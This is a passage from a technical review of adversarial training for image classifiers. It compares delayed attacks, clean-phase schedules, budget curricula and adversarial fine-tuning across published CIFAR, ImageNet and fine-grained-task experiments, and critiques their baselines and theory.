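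The same effect appeared on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4%, and on ImageNet, where it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with a budget of ε = 4. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, but none alone did much better than early stopping. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), robust overfitting is still a central difficulty, and early stopping and parameter averaging solve it only partly.

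The peak of 56.8% is 3.2 points above the best delayed network, so an undelayed network stopped at the right moment can be more robust than a delayed one. However, the undelayed network had 1.8 points less clean accuracy and needed at least 100 epochs of attacks. The comparison is also imperfect because Rice and colleagues used a stronger penalty on large weights and chose the peak using the test images. Using the test images probably matters little. When they chose the stopping point for a ResNet-18 using 1,000 images held out from training, its robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at the peak.

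When stopped early, Gupta and colleagues' own network trained without a delay reached only 49.2%. Their stopping rule used the loss on clean images, which does not show when robustness peaks. The rule stopped training about 15 epochs after the first learning-rate drop, by which time much of the robustness had probably been lost.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, found that robust accuracy stayed level if the learning rate was never cut, but began to fall soon after any cut. They also found that larger cuts made the fall worse. They argue that small updates let the network form a more intricate boundary between classes and so memorise the attacked training images.

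If an attack adds faint cat-like patterns to a training picture of a dog, a network that memorises the picture learns to associate those patterns with dogs. An attacker can then strengthen the cat-like patterns in a test picture of a cat to make the network answer "dog". As evidence, Wang, Li and colleagues collected attacked training pictures that the network had misclassified at epoch 60. Without a drop in the learning rate, the network still classified fewer than a quarter of them correctly after epoch 150. With a drop, it classified most of them correctly, but its test robustness fell.

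Gupta and colleagues instead attributed their gains to the delay stopping the network from overfitting to irrelevant attacks early in training. But overfitting is unlikely in the first 85 epochs, when the learning rate is still high. The delay also did not shorten the period when overfitting usually happens, since the delayed and undelayed networks both trained on attacks throughout the 55 epochs after the rate first dropped. More plausibly, the delayed network entered this period having fitted the attacked training pictures less closely, and so had less time to memorise them. Its higher training loss is consistent with this. It did overfit eventually, since its robust accuracy was 53.6% in the run that stopped early and 49.7% in the full run.

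A direct test is to remove the overfitting another way and see whether the delay still helps. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TE, a form of PGD training that avoids robust overfitting. They trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. As before, the second column of the table gives the sum of the learning rate over the epochs after the switch.

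| Switch point | Learning rate left | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10.55 | 5.0 | 81.93% | 50.50% |
| Epoch 90 | 1.55 | 3.4 | 81.20% | 49.44% |
| Epoch 100 | 0.55 | 3.2 | 81.23% | 49.02% |
| Epoch 110 | 0.45 | 3.0 | 81.67% | 49.11% |
| Epoch 140 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 81.43% | 47.20% |
| Epoch 150 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 77.27% | 43.60% |
| Epoch 160 | 0.04 | 2.1 | 78.27% | 43.22% |

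No delayed network was as robust as the undelayed one. Switching at epoch 90 lowered robustness by 1.1 points, a small drop but well above the 0.1-point variation between repeated runs. Clean accuracy did not improve. These results are the best evidence that the gains of 2020 came from reduced overfitting, although they cover only one network and one dataset. Delaying the attacks still looks like a good way to save time, since switching at epoch 110 cut training time by 40% and lowered robustness by 1.4 points.

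The results also refine the advice about the learning rate. Switching at epoch 110, after the first drop, did little harm here, whereas Gupta and colleagues' switch at 102 clearly did harm. Their rate fell again three epochs later, so the learning rates over the epochs after the switch summed to 0.08, compared with 0.45 in Li and colleagues' schedule. The amount of learning that remains after the switch seems to be the deciding factor, and the first drop is only a convenient marker. Li and colleagues recommend switching between epochs 110 and 140, but by 140 the loss of robustness was already 3.3 points.

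They use the neural tangent kernel to explain why an early clean phase does little harm. The kernel is a table of how strongly an update based on one picture changes the network's output for another. In their networks, it changed quickly during the first ten epochs, hardly changed until epoch 100, and changed again when the learning rate fell. Clean and adversarial training produced similar kernels until the learning rate fell, and different ones afterward. On this view, the first half of training builds much the same network with or without attacks. The networks cannot be identical, though, because one trained only on clean pictures has no robustness at that stage.

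### Combining the delay with other savings

Gong (2023), in *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation*, combined the delay with a cheaper attack. Gong computes the gradient J only once, at the clean picture, and estimates the gradient after a change δ as

J + Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes across the picture. Since H is expensive to compute, Gong's main algorithm replaces it with JJᵀ, the product of the gradient with itself. The estimate then simplifies to

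J + J(J · δ) = (1 + J · δ) J

This has the same signs as J unless J · δ is below −1, which would mean that the random start had already lowered the estimated loss by more than 1. So in nearly all cases, all ten steps follow the FGSM direction. With steps of 1 and ε = 8, they add up to one step of 1.25ε from a random start, which is the one-step attack of *Fast is better than free*.

Gong trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and switched at epoch 100 in the delayed runs.

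| Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 563 | 86.60% | 46.26% |
| PGD, delayed | 307 | 86.82% | 43.08% |
| Approximate gradient | 277 | 87.83% | 44.54% |
| Approximate gradient, delayed | 159 | 88.48% | 42.32% |

The delay lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 points with PGD and 2.2 with the approximate gradient. With early stopping, the reduction with PGD was 1.4 points. Gong switched after the first drop in the learning rate, at epoch 60, which Gupta and colleagues had advised against. However, the remaining learning rate summed to about 0.6, and Li and colleagues lost less accuracy than Gong with a similar sum remaining, so the sum is only a rough guide.

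Gong's ResNet-50, trained with attacks from the start, also suggests that the smaller networks in Gupta and colleagues' 2020 study may have been poorly trained. It was 11 points more accurate on clean pictures than their ResNet-50 and five points more robust. Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 beat the 2020 study's ResNet-18 by a similar margin. Gains over poorly trained baselines may not carry over to well-trained ones.

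The delay has had more success in object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) built a detector on top of an adversarially trained image classifier. They trained the detector on clean pictures for 30 epochs, then on one-step attacks for the last 20. Mean average precision scores how well a detector finds and labels objects, from 0 to 1. On the Pascal VOC dataset, the attack phase raised this score under ten-step PGD from 0.202 to 0.252 and lowered the clean score from 0.671 to 0.648. Training took 1.91 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 13.47 times for an earlier method that scored 0.224 under attack.

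Awais and colleagues also varied the switch point. Robustness improved as they moved it from epoch 2 to epoch 35 and declined when they moved it later, so a long delay increased robustness as well as saving time. But their clean phase started from a robust classifier, which already had much of the robustness that a network trained from scratch must acquire after the switch. The attacks were also one-step, and fewer epochs of one-step training leave less opportunity for catastrophic overfitting. Either could explain why waiting helped, so the result is weak evidence about when to introduce iterative attacks to a new network.

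A developer can also save time by attacking in every epoch but only on some of the pictures. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked a quarter of each batch, favouring pictures on which the network's decision was close. They drew pictures at random with weights proportional to 1/|margin|, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A picture with a margin of 0.5 was therefore four times as likely to be drawn as one with a margin of 2. The loss combined the attacked quarter with the clean versions of the whole batch.

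On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 79.32% clean accuracy and 40.25% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Attacking every picture gave 78.73% and 38.02%. Attacking a random quarter gave only 71.28% and 30.23%, so the choice of pictures made a large difference in this experiment. Even the highest robust accuracy, 40.25%, is low for a ResNet-18, and Ye and colleagues report no results for attacks other than PGD.

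Training time also fell by a smaller proportion than the number of attacks did. It dropped from 256 minutes to 199, or by 22%, although the paper describes this as nearly a twofold reduction. Delaying the attacks, as Gupta and colleagues did, cut training time by 36% on the same type of network and required no calculation to decide which pictures to attack.

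## A 2025 experiment: how much of training can be clean

The delay experiments of 2020 and 2023 lowered the learning rate in sudden steps, and the best time to switch from clean to adversarial training depended on when those steps happened. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang Yu-Hang and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly and varied the share of training spent on clean images. Clean training could take up to 30% of the run without reducing robustness, and it raised clean accuracy a little. But their networks were far less robust than similar networks trained by others, and most of the gains in robustness were too small to distinguish from chance.

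### Twenty clean epochs

In the main experiment, a network was trained on clean images for 20 epochs and on attacked images for the remaining 80. The attack was 20-step PGD with ε = 8 and a step size of 2. The comparison network was trained on attacked images for all 100 epochs. Both used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the update size for each parameter, and a learning rate that fell from 0.001 to zero along half a cosine wave.

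The clean-trained network had little robustness when the attacks began, but it gained a good deal within a few epochs, sometimes within one. The researchers call this the "magic phase", and Gupta and colleagues saw a similar jump in 2020. Much of the clean-trained network's gain is catching up, because the comparison network had already been learning to resist attacks for 20 epochs by then. A fast rise therefore doesn't show that the clean-trained network will end up more robust.

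The researchers then varied the length of the clean phase on CIFAR-10. The table's second column, calculated from the cosine schedule, gives the share of the summed learning rate that remained after the switch.

| Clean share of training | Learning rate left | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.5% | 40.13% |
| 10% | 80% | 68.41% | 40.42% |
| 20% | 61% | 68.41% | 40.17% |
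| 30% | 44% | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40% | 30% | 67.14% | 39.11% |
| 50% | 18% | 64.02% | 36.8% |
| 60% | 10% | 62.1% | 35.06% |

*Ignition Phase* does not name the attack behind the last column, but the figures are close to those it gives for 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy hardly changed until the clean share passed 30%, then fell with each further increase.

Clean accuracy also fell. The network that trained on clean images for 60 epochs finished 5.4 points below the one that had no clean phase. Adversarial training evidently undoes part of what the network learned in the clean phase, and a late switch leaves too little time to recover. Clean accuracy also dropped at the latest switch points that Li and colleagues tested.

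The shrinking learning rate explains only part of the decline. In Li and colleagues' experiment, switching at epoch 90 left about 15% of the summed learning rate and lowered robustness by 1.1 points, while a switch that left 18% here lowered it by 3.3 points. Their network then trained on attacks for 110 epochs, compared with 50 here, so the number of updates after the switch may matter too.

The time saved is modest. On a ResNet-50, a clean epoch took 19 seconds and an epoch with attacks took 124, so clean phases of 10, 20 and 30 epochs cut training time by 8%, 17% and 25%. The percentage of time saved can never exceed the percentage of epochs that are clean. Gupta and colleagues saved more because their clean phase took up more than half of the run.

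### Results under AutoAttack

The next table compares training without a clean phase to training with 20 clean epochs. The paper reports the CIFAR-10 comparison three times with slightly different figures.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (first) | 70.16% → 72.97% | 40.88% → 41.46% | 36.23% → 36.21% |
| CIFAR-10 (second) | 69.63% → 71.33% | 41.12% → 41.79% | 36.25% → 36.70% |
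| CIFAR-10 (third) | 71.03% → 72.41% | 41.01% → 41.17% | 35.70% → 36.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.07% → 45.85% | 19.77% → 19.32% | 16.63% → 16.23% |
| MNIST | 99.47% → 99.49% | 96.85% → 96.94% | 48.74% → 46.49% |

The researchers report no repeated runs or error ranges, and they don't say which network each table describes. In *ExGrad* (2026), three runs of PGD training on CIFAR-10 had standard deviations of 0.47 points in clean accuracy and 0.21 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. If the 2025 runs varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points in clean accuracy and 0.3 under AutoAttack.

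By this measure, the clean phase probably raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, since all three gains are between 1.4 and 2.8 points. The evidence that it improved robustness is weak. Accuracy under AutoAttack changed by −0.02, 0.45 and 0.87 points in the three comparisons.

The drop of 2.25 points on MNIST is harder to interpret because the test allowed much larger changes than either network had trained on. The researchers trained on changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale for every dataset, but their MNIST AutoAttack test allowed changes of up to 64.

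The low accuracy of the undelayed networks is a bigger problem. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on ten-step PGD and reached 82.52% clean accuracy and 48.51% under AutoAttack. Both figures are about 12 points higher than in the first comparison above, although ResNet-18 is the smallest convolutional network that Wang Yu-Hang and colleagues used.

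Adam may account for some of the gap. When Pang and colleagues switched to it from their usual optimiser, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 44.04%, but clean accuracy rose slightly to 83.20%. Their initial learning rate was also a tenth of the 2025 experiment's.

The network design is another likely cause. Wang Yu-Hang and colleagues took their ResNets from a standard software library and report changing only the last layer. The library's versions are designed for the larger images of ImageNet, and their first layers shrink an image to a quarter of its width and height, so a CIFAR-10 image is only an 8 by 8 grid when it reaches the main part of the network.

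Other recent papers also have weak baselines. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports 73.87% clean accuracy and 36.09% under 50-step PGD for a network of similar size. But a method that improves a weak baseline might not improve a better-trained network.

The largest gain in the 2025 study was over its weakest baseline, TRADES, an alternative to the usual adversarial training loss. Using 20 clean epochs raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.61% to 21.91% and clean accuracy from 72.07% to 77.85%. For comparison, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 46.98% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no clean phase.

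### The proposed explanation

Wang Yu-Hang and colleagues divide the network into a feature extractor and a classifier. They suggest that clean training quickly builds useful features, such as edges and textures, and begins to group pictures by class, so that adversarial training then only has to refine these features. A network attacked from the start has to learn to recognise objects and resist attacks at the same time.

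They also draw on a 2019 argument by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class but that an attacker can easily alter. This is a reason to keep the clean phase short, because clean training teaches the network to use these patterns and adversarial training then has to remove them.

Their result for ViT-S, a vision transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, fits the explanation poorly. The network started from pretrained weights and so already had well-developed features, yet its rapid rise in robustness took about ten epochs, longer than for the other networks. They suggest that its more complex architecture slowed it down.

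For theoretical support, they use an error bound from a 2024 analysis of curriculum adversarial training by Shi and Liu:

R_adv(h_T) ≤ (1/T) Σ R̂ₜ(hₜ) + (L/T) Σ W₁(Dₜ, Dₜ₊₁) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n))

The left side is the final network's average loss on attacked pictures. The first term on the right is the training loss averaged over T rounds, where hₜ is the network in round t. In the second term, Dₜ is the distribution of pictures used in round t, clean or attacked. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one round's pictures would have to move to match the next round's. L limits how fast the loss changes as a picture changes. The last term shrinks as the number of training pictures, n, grows, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

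The researchers argue that a clean phase reduces the second term if the distance is measured between features instead of pixels. This requires clean training to bring the features of clean and attacked pictures closer together, which they assume without reporting any measurements. The assumption is doubtful because a clean-trained network has little robustness, so small changes to the pixels must move its features far enough to change the predicted class.

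To test the assumption, they could measure the distance between the features of clean and attacked pictures at epoch 20, both in a clean-trained network and in one attacked from the start. They would need to divide this distance by the typical distance between classes, because a network can bring all its features closer together by shrinking them. Repeating this with clean phases of different lengths would show whether a smaller distance at the switch leads to greater robustness at the end of training.

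The derivation also assumes without justification that the final network's loss in the last round is no higher than the average loss over all rounds. Suppose the loss is 0.3 in each of 20 clean rounds, then 1.3 in each of 80 rounds with attacks. The average is 1.1, which is below the final loss of 1.3, so the inequality fails in the kind of training the researchers propose.

The bound also overstates the benefit of clean training. Clean rounds have a low training loss, and the distribution of pictures does not change between them, so with L held fixed, a longer clean phase would tend to lower the first two terms. In the experiment, however, robustness fell once the clean share passed 30%.

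### Why strong attacks slow the start of training

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation that needs no assumption about features. They use a model with one parameter, θ, and one input, x = 1, whose loss is

L(θ) = log(1 + e^(θx))

Training should make θ negative, which lowers the loss. At θ = 0, the model gives both classes equal probability, and the slope of the loss is 0.5. An attacker with ε = 0.6 can reduce x to 0.4, which cuts the slope toward negative θ to 0.2, so training starts less than half as fast. With ε = 1.2, the attacker can push x down to −0.2. Moving θ in either direction then raises the worst-case loss, so the best option is to stay at θ = 0, where the model ignores the input.

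Real networks also start with parameters close to zero. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 through its first 2,000 updates. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the parameters moved less and the training error fell more slowly. In narrow networks, a large budget could also leave every unit in a layer stuck at zero, so the network assigned every picture to the same class. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks had failed in the same way.

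Large budgets cause a different problem late in training. A tiny change in the parameters can alter which change to the picture is the worst, and the gradient then jumps. For two sets of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, the difference between their gradients is at most

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

where A and B limit how fast the gradient changes with the parameters and with the picture. The first part disappears as the two sets of parameters come together, but the second does not, so the network may never settle. A clean phase at the start would not solve this.

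To make the start of training easier, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues increased the perturbation budget gradually from zero. On CIFAR-10, a linear ramp raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.0% to 46.5% and left clean accuracy at about 81.4%. A VGG network gained nearly five points of clean accuracy but almost no robustness. On MNIST, with a large budget of 0.4, accuracy under Square Attack rose from 80.4% to 83.0%. The ramp also made MNIST training work over a wider range of learning rates.

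The CIFAR-10 figures describe networks at the end of 200 epochs, by which time robust overfitting has usually set in. Pang, Yang and colleagues instead tested the saved copy of each network that was most accurate under PGD. Ramps lasting 10, 15 or 20 epochs made almost no difference, with accuracy under AutoAttack between 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% without a ramp. A gradual start seems to help little when the budget is moderate and overfitting is controlled, much as Li and colleagues found for clean phases.

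### Curricula that make the attacks harder by degrees

A ramp is one kind of curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easy examples to hard ones. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) kept the budget at ε = 8 and raised the number of attack steps. The network trained first on clean pictures, then on one-step attacks, then two-step attacks, and so on up to seven. Each stage lasted until accuracy on held-out pictures had not improved for ten epochs, and the next stage started from the best network so far. Each step of a k-step attack had size ε/k, so a longer attack followed the curve of the loss more closely but could move no further.

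The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack tested. The attacks included PGD with up to 100 steps, a Carlini-Wagner attack and black-box attacks.

| Training | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks throughout | 45.39% | 46.18% |
| Curriculum | 41.09% | 41.40% |
| Curriculum, mixed batches | 2.85% | 1.20% |
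| Curriculum, rounded pixels | 62.78% | 61.25% |
| Curriculum, mixed batches, rounded pixels | 65.93% | 69.27% |

The curriculum alone lowered robustness by more than four points. Cai and colleagues found that networks became vulnerable again to attacks from earlier in training. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, accuracy against six-step attacks was close to 100% after the seven-step stage but below 10% during the nine-step stage.

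They therefore mixed attacks of all the earlier strengths into each batch. The ResNet-50 learned to resist the weak attacks in its training, but not stronger ones. It correctly classified 73.36% of CIFAR-10 pictures under every attack of up to seven steps, but only 2.85% under the full set of attacks.

The large gains appeared only when the network rounded each pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the picture. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it can mask the network's gradients. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that attackers had broken defenses that used rounding alone. Their black-box tests don't need those gradients, but they can't replace a white-box attack designed to get around the rounding. The gains are therefore weak evidence for the curriculum.

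Wang Yu-Hang and colleagues also ran this curriculum, apparently without the rounding. It raised clean accuracy from 71.03% to 73.02% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.70% to 34.61%. The simple clean phase did better under AutoAttack, at 36.57%.

The number of steps is a crude measure of an attack's strength, because the same number can nearly reach the worst case for one picture and fall well short for another. Wang, Ma and colleagues instead stopped each attack once c, their measure of how much it still had to gain, fell to a threshold. At epoch t, the threshold was

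cₜ = max( c_max − t · c_max / T′, 0 )

They set c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100 for a CIFAR-10 run of 120 epochs. The threshold therefore fell from 0.5 at the start to 0.25 at epoch 50, and was zero for the last 20 epochs. During those 20 epochs, every attack ran all ten steps unless it converged completely.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, PGD throughout | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
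| Eight layers, curriculum by steps | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Eight layers, curriculum by c | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet, PGD throughout | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet, curriculum by steps | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| WideResNet, curriculum by c | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

Controlling c worked better than counting steps, but the gains over ordinary PGD training were under one point against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The results also predate AutoAttack and are reported without ranges.

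A low c in the first epochs may mean only that the network barely responds to its input yet. If the loss and its gradient are ten times smaller, c is ten times smaller too, even though the attack is no closer to the worst case. The experiment in which FGSM replaced PGD for the first 20 epochs is better evidence that early attacks can be weak.

Pang, Yang and colleagues tested a related method that stops attacks sooner in early training and lets them run longer later. It raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to as much as 86.56%. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point under ten-step PGD, but by about two points or more under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone could therefore understate how much robustness such a curriculum loses.

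### A longer clean phase for unbalanced data

The idea for the 2025 experiment came from earlier work by some of the same researchers on data with far fewer pictures in some classes than in others. In *TAET*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had ten times as many pictures as its smallest. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean pictures for 40 of 100 epochs, then on pictures attacked with ten-step PGD, using a loss that penalises large differences between classes. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

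The 40 clean epochs raised clean accuracy by 7.19 points and balanced accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.04 points over the second phase alone. The gain in clean accuracy is much larger than any in the later CIFAR-10 comparisons of ordinary PGD training. Wang Yu-Hang and colleagues suggest that a network needs more clean training to learn the basic features of rare classes. On balanced CIFAR-10, making 40% of training clean had slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

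Overfitting may again explain some of the gain, because Wang, Guo and colleagues tested the networks from the final epoch without early stopping and intended the clean phase partly as a remedy for robust overfitting. The full method reached 30.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, 5.3 points above AT-BSL, an earlier method for unbalanced data, but the clean phase contributed only about one of those points.

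The experiment also included a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, trained from scratch. With AT-BSL, it scored exactly 10% on clean pictures and under every attack, as a network would if it gave every picture the same label. With the two-phase method, it reached 22.65% on clean pictures and 14.72% under AutoAttack. This result fits the loss-landscape account if strong attacks kept the first network near its starting point. But the two methods also used different losses, so the clean phase may not be the reason for the improvement.

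## Fine-tuning a finished clean model: raising the attack strength gradually

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model, often on a new task. If the model has seen only clean pictures, fine-tuning it on attacks introduces them as late as possible. Gupta and colleagues advised against waiting that long because the learning rate is low at the end of clean training, but fine-tuning avoids this problem by starting a new learning-rate schedule. Fine-tuning would also be convenient, since nearly all widely used models in public repositories were trained on clean pictures, as Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues point out in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*.

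Fine-tuning clean-trained networks on full-strength attacks has worked well when the task stays the same. On new and difficult tasks, the networks often learn almost nothing this way, and gradually increasing the perturbation budget helps a great deal.

### Ten epochs of attacks on a finished network

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, trained a WideResNet-28x10 on clean images for 200 epochs and then fine-tuned it on PGD examples for ten. During fine-tuning, the learning rate starts low, rises smoothly for a few epochs and then falls quickly. The slow start is meant to preserve what the network learned from clean images, and the fast fall leaves it little time to overfit.

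They had some evidence for lowering the learning rate quickly. Starting from one clean-trained ResNet-18, they compared six schedules that halved the rate at different intervals. Longer intervals made the network more resistant to attacks on its training pictures but less accurate on test pictures, both clean and attacked. This comparison doesn't show how much the slow start contributes.

The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD, with ε = 8 for CIFAR-100 and ε = 2 for ImageNet.

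| Dataset | Training | Clean | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | PGD throughout | 62% | 20.50% | about 5,000 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean, then ten epochs of PGD | 68.15% | 23.29% | 486 minutes |
| ImageNet | PGD throughout | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 hours |
| ImageNet | Clean, then ten epochs of PGD | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |

The fine-tuning times evidently leave out the clean training, which took about 750 minutes on CIFAR-100. A developer who has to do both phases cuts training time on that dataset by a factor of four instead of ten.

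On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network reached 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% robust accuracy. Jeddi and colleagues compared the robust accuracy with 45.84% for a network trained with PGD throughout, but that network was slightly different and was measured at the end of a full run. A WideResNet that Rice and colleagues trained adversarially from the start peaked at 56.8% under a ten-step attack before it overfitted. Ten epochs of fine-tuning therefore seem to avoid most of the overfitting without matching the best result of adversarial training from the start.

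Starting from a better clean model also improved robustness. When Jeddi and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 whose clean training included about a billion extra images, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 43.0% to 50.5%. They tested all of these networks only with PGD.

### Clean weights as a starting point on ImageNet

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, started full adversarial training from networks trained on clean images. They noted that short fine-tuning had not matched full adversarial training in earlier work, and that adversarial training on ImageNet from random initialization can fail completely. The early stages of training are easier for a network that already has a low loss on clean images.

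They trained each network for 50 epochs on two-step attacks with ε = 4 and tested it with AutoAttack. The first figure in each table cell is for training from random weights, and the second is for training from clean-trained weights. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. A convolutional stem is a few convolutional layers that replace a vision transformer's usual step of cutting the image into patches.

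| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% → 69.4% | 37.1% → 41.6% |
| ViT-S | 61.5% → 66.8% | 31.8% → 39.1% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 62.8% → 71.2% | 34.4% → 44.3% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose for every network, a more consistent gain than any delay had produced on CIFAR. Part of the gain may come from longer training, since the networks that started from clean models trained for many more epochs in total. Extending the adversarial phase from 50 to 300 epochs later added another two to six points of robust accuracy. However, the extra training used the same ImageNet images, and starting from a model trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset brought no further benefit.

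Starting from a clean model also made it possible to use heavy data augmentation, which crops, mixes and distorts the training pictures. This raised the ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%. The same augmentation made training fail when a ConvNeXt started from random parameters.

Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned their ε = 4 networks for 25 epochs at ε = 8. Their largest ConvNeXt reached 71.7% clean and 33.2% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 28.7% for the best earlier network, a large transformer trained at ε = 8 from the start. The networks differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of training in two stages, but the result fits the idea that training on small input changes first helps a network resist larger ones.

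### Full-strength attacks postpone learning of a new task

In the experiments so far, the network had already learned the classes when the attacks began. To move a model to a new task, the developer replaces its last layer with a randomly initialized one for the new classes, so the network has to learn those classes and resistance to attacks at the same time.

Ngnawé and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tried this with six models trained on clean images. Two were vision transformers (ViT and Swin) and two were convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet-50). The other two were a ViT and a ConvNeXt trained with CLIP, which teaches a model to match pictures with captions. The five new tasks were recognising aircraft variants, car models, bird species (CUB), dog breeds and everyday objects (Caltech-256). Each model trained for 50 epochs on seven-step Auto-PGD attacks.

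Accuracy on held-out pictures rose from the first epoch with clean fine-tuning, but stayed near zero at first with attacks at ε = 4. It passed 5% at about epoch 10 on Caltech, at about epoch 25 on Cars and only after epoch 30 on Aircraft. With larger attack budgets it took longer to rise, and in some runs it never reached 5%. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues likewise report in *LORE* that adversarial fine-tuning of visual encoders is often unstable early on, and that this instability harms the encoders' performance on clean pictures.

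Longer waits were correlated with lower final accuracy, with an absolute correlation above 0.9. The wait itself may do harm, because the learning rate fell along a cosine curve and only about a tenth of the learning rate summed over training was left by epoch 30. But a hard task could also cause both the long wait and the low accuracy, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the wait is the only cause.

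In the first 20 epochs of Swin's training on Cars, the loss on clean pictures was almost the same as the loss on attacked ones, and neither fell much. The network may have been giving nearly the same answer for every picture, which would produce this pattern.

### A schedule for the budget

Ngnawé and colleagues' remedy is to start with clean pictures and then raise the budget in a straight line. If ε_goal is the target budget, the budget at epoch t is α(t) · ε_goal, where

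α(t) = 0 when t < T₁

α(t) = (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) when T₁ ≤ t < T₂

α(t) = 1 when t ≥ T₂

They set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, so for a target of 4, the budget grows by 0.16 per epoch and reaches 1.6 at epoch 22. They chose 12 because Swin needed 11 epochs of clean fine-tuning on Aircraft to reach 90% of its final accuracy, and 37 because that was the average wait under full-strength attacks.

By epoch 37, only about 3% of the cosine schedule's summed learning rate remains, so the network does nearly all of its learning on clean images and on attacks weaker than those in the final test. An abrupt switch that late badly damaged robustness on CIFAR-10, but here the network has been adapting to weaker attacks for 25 epochs and has much less left to learn.

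The next table compares attacks at full strength throughout with the schedule, at ε = 4. Robust accuracy is accuracy under ten-step Auto-PGD.

| Model and task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, Aircraft | 6.40% → 58.60% | 2.80% → 13.20% |
| ViT, Dogs | 56.40% → 70.69% | 19.97% → 15.69% |
| ConvNeXt, Cars | 69.60% → 88.90% | 43.20% → 57.70% |
| ConvNeXt, Dogs | 68.90% → 78.39% | 31.61% → 26.31% |
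| ResNet-50, Caltech | 67.47% → 76.55% | 40.02% → 34.74% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.80% → 90.90% | 1.60% → 74.10% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and task. It raised robust accuracy in 21 of them and lowered it in nine, by at most 5.3 points. On Aircraft and Cars, where full-strength training often failed outright, every model became more robust. All nine losses were on Caltech, CUB and Dogs, in models that had learned a fair amount at full strength. The schedule's main benefit seems to be rescuing runs that would otherwise get stuck. Elsewhere it tends to trade some robustness for clean accuracy.

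At ε = 8, full-strength training failed more often and the schedule helped more. The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations and robust accuracy in 27 of them, according to the paper's table, though the count in its text is 28. ViT on Aircraft rose from 3.0% to 57.0% in clean accuracy but only from 2.0% to 6.7% in robust accuracy, so the schedule can restore a model's clean accuracy and still leave it easy to fool.

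Some budgets are too large for any training method. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves for a mathematical model of the data that once an ℓ2 budget is as large as the signal separating the classes, every classifier errs on at least 25% of attacked pictures. The budget of 4 was not too large even on Aircraft, where the CLIP ConvNeXt reached 50.7% robust accuracy with the schedule. It reached 2.5% without the schedule, so that failure came from the training method.

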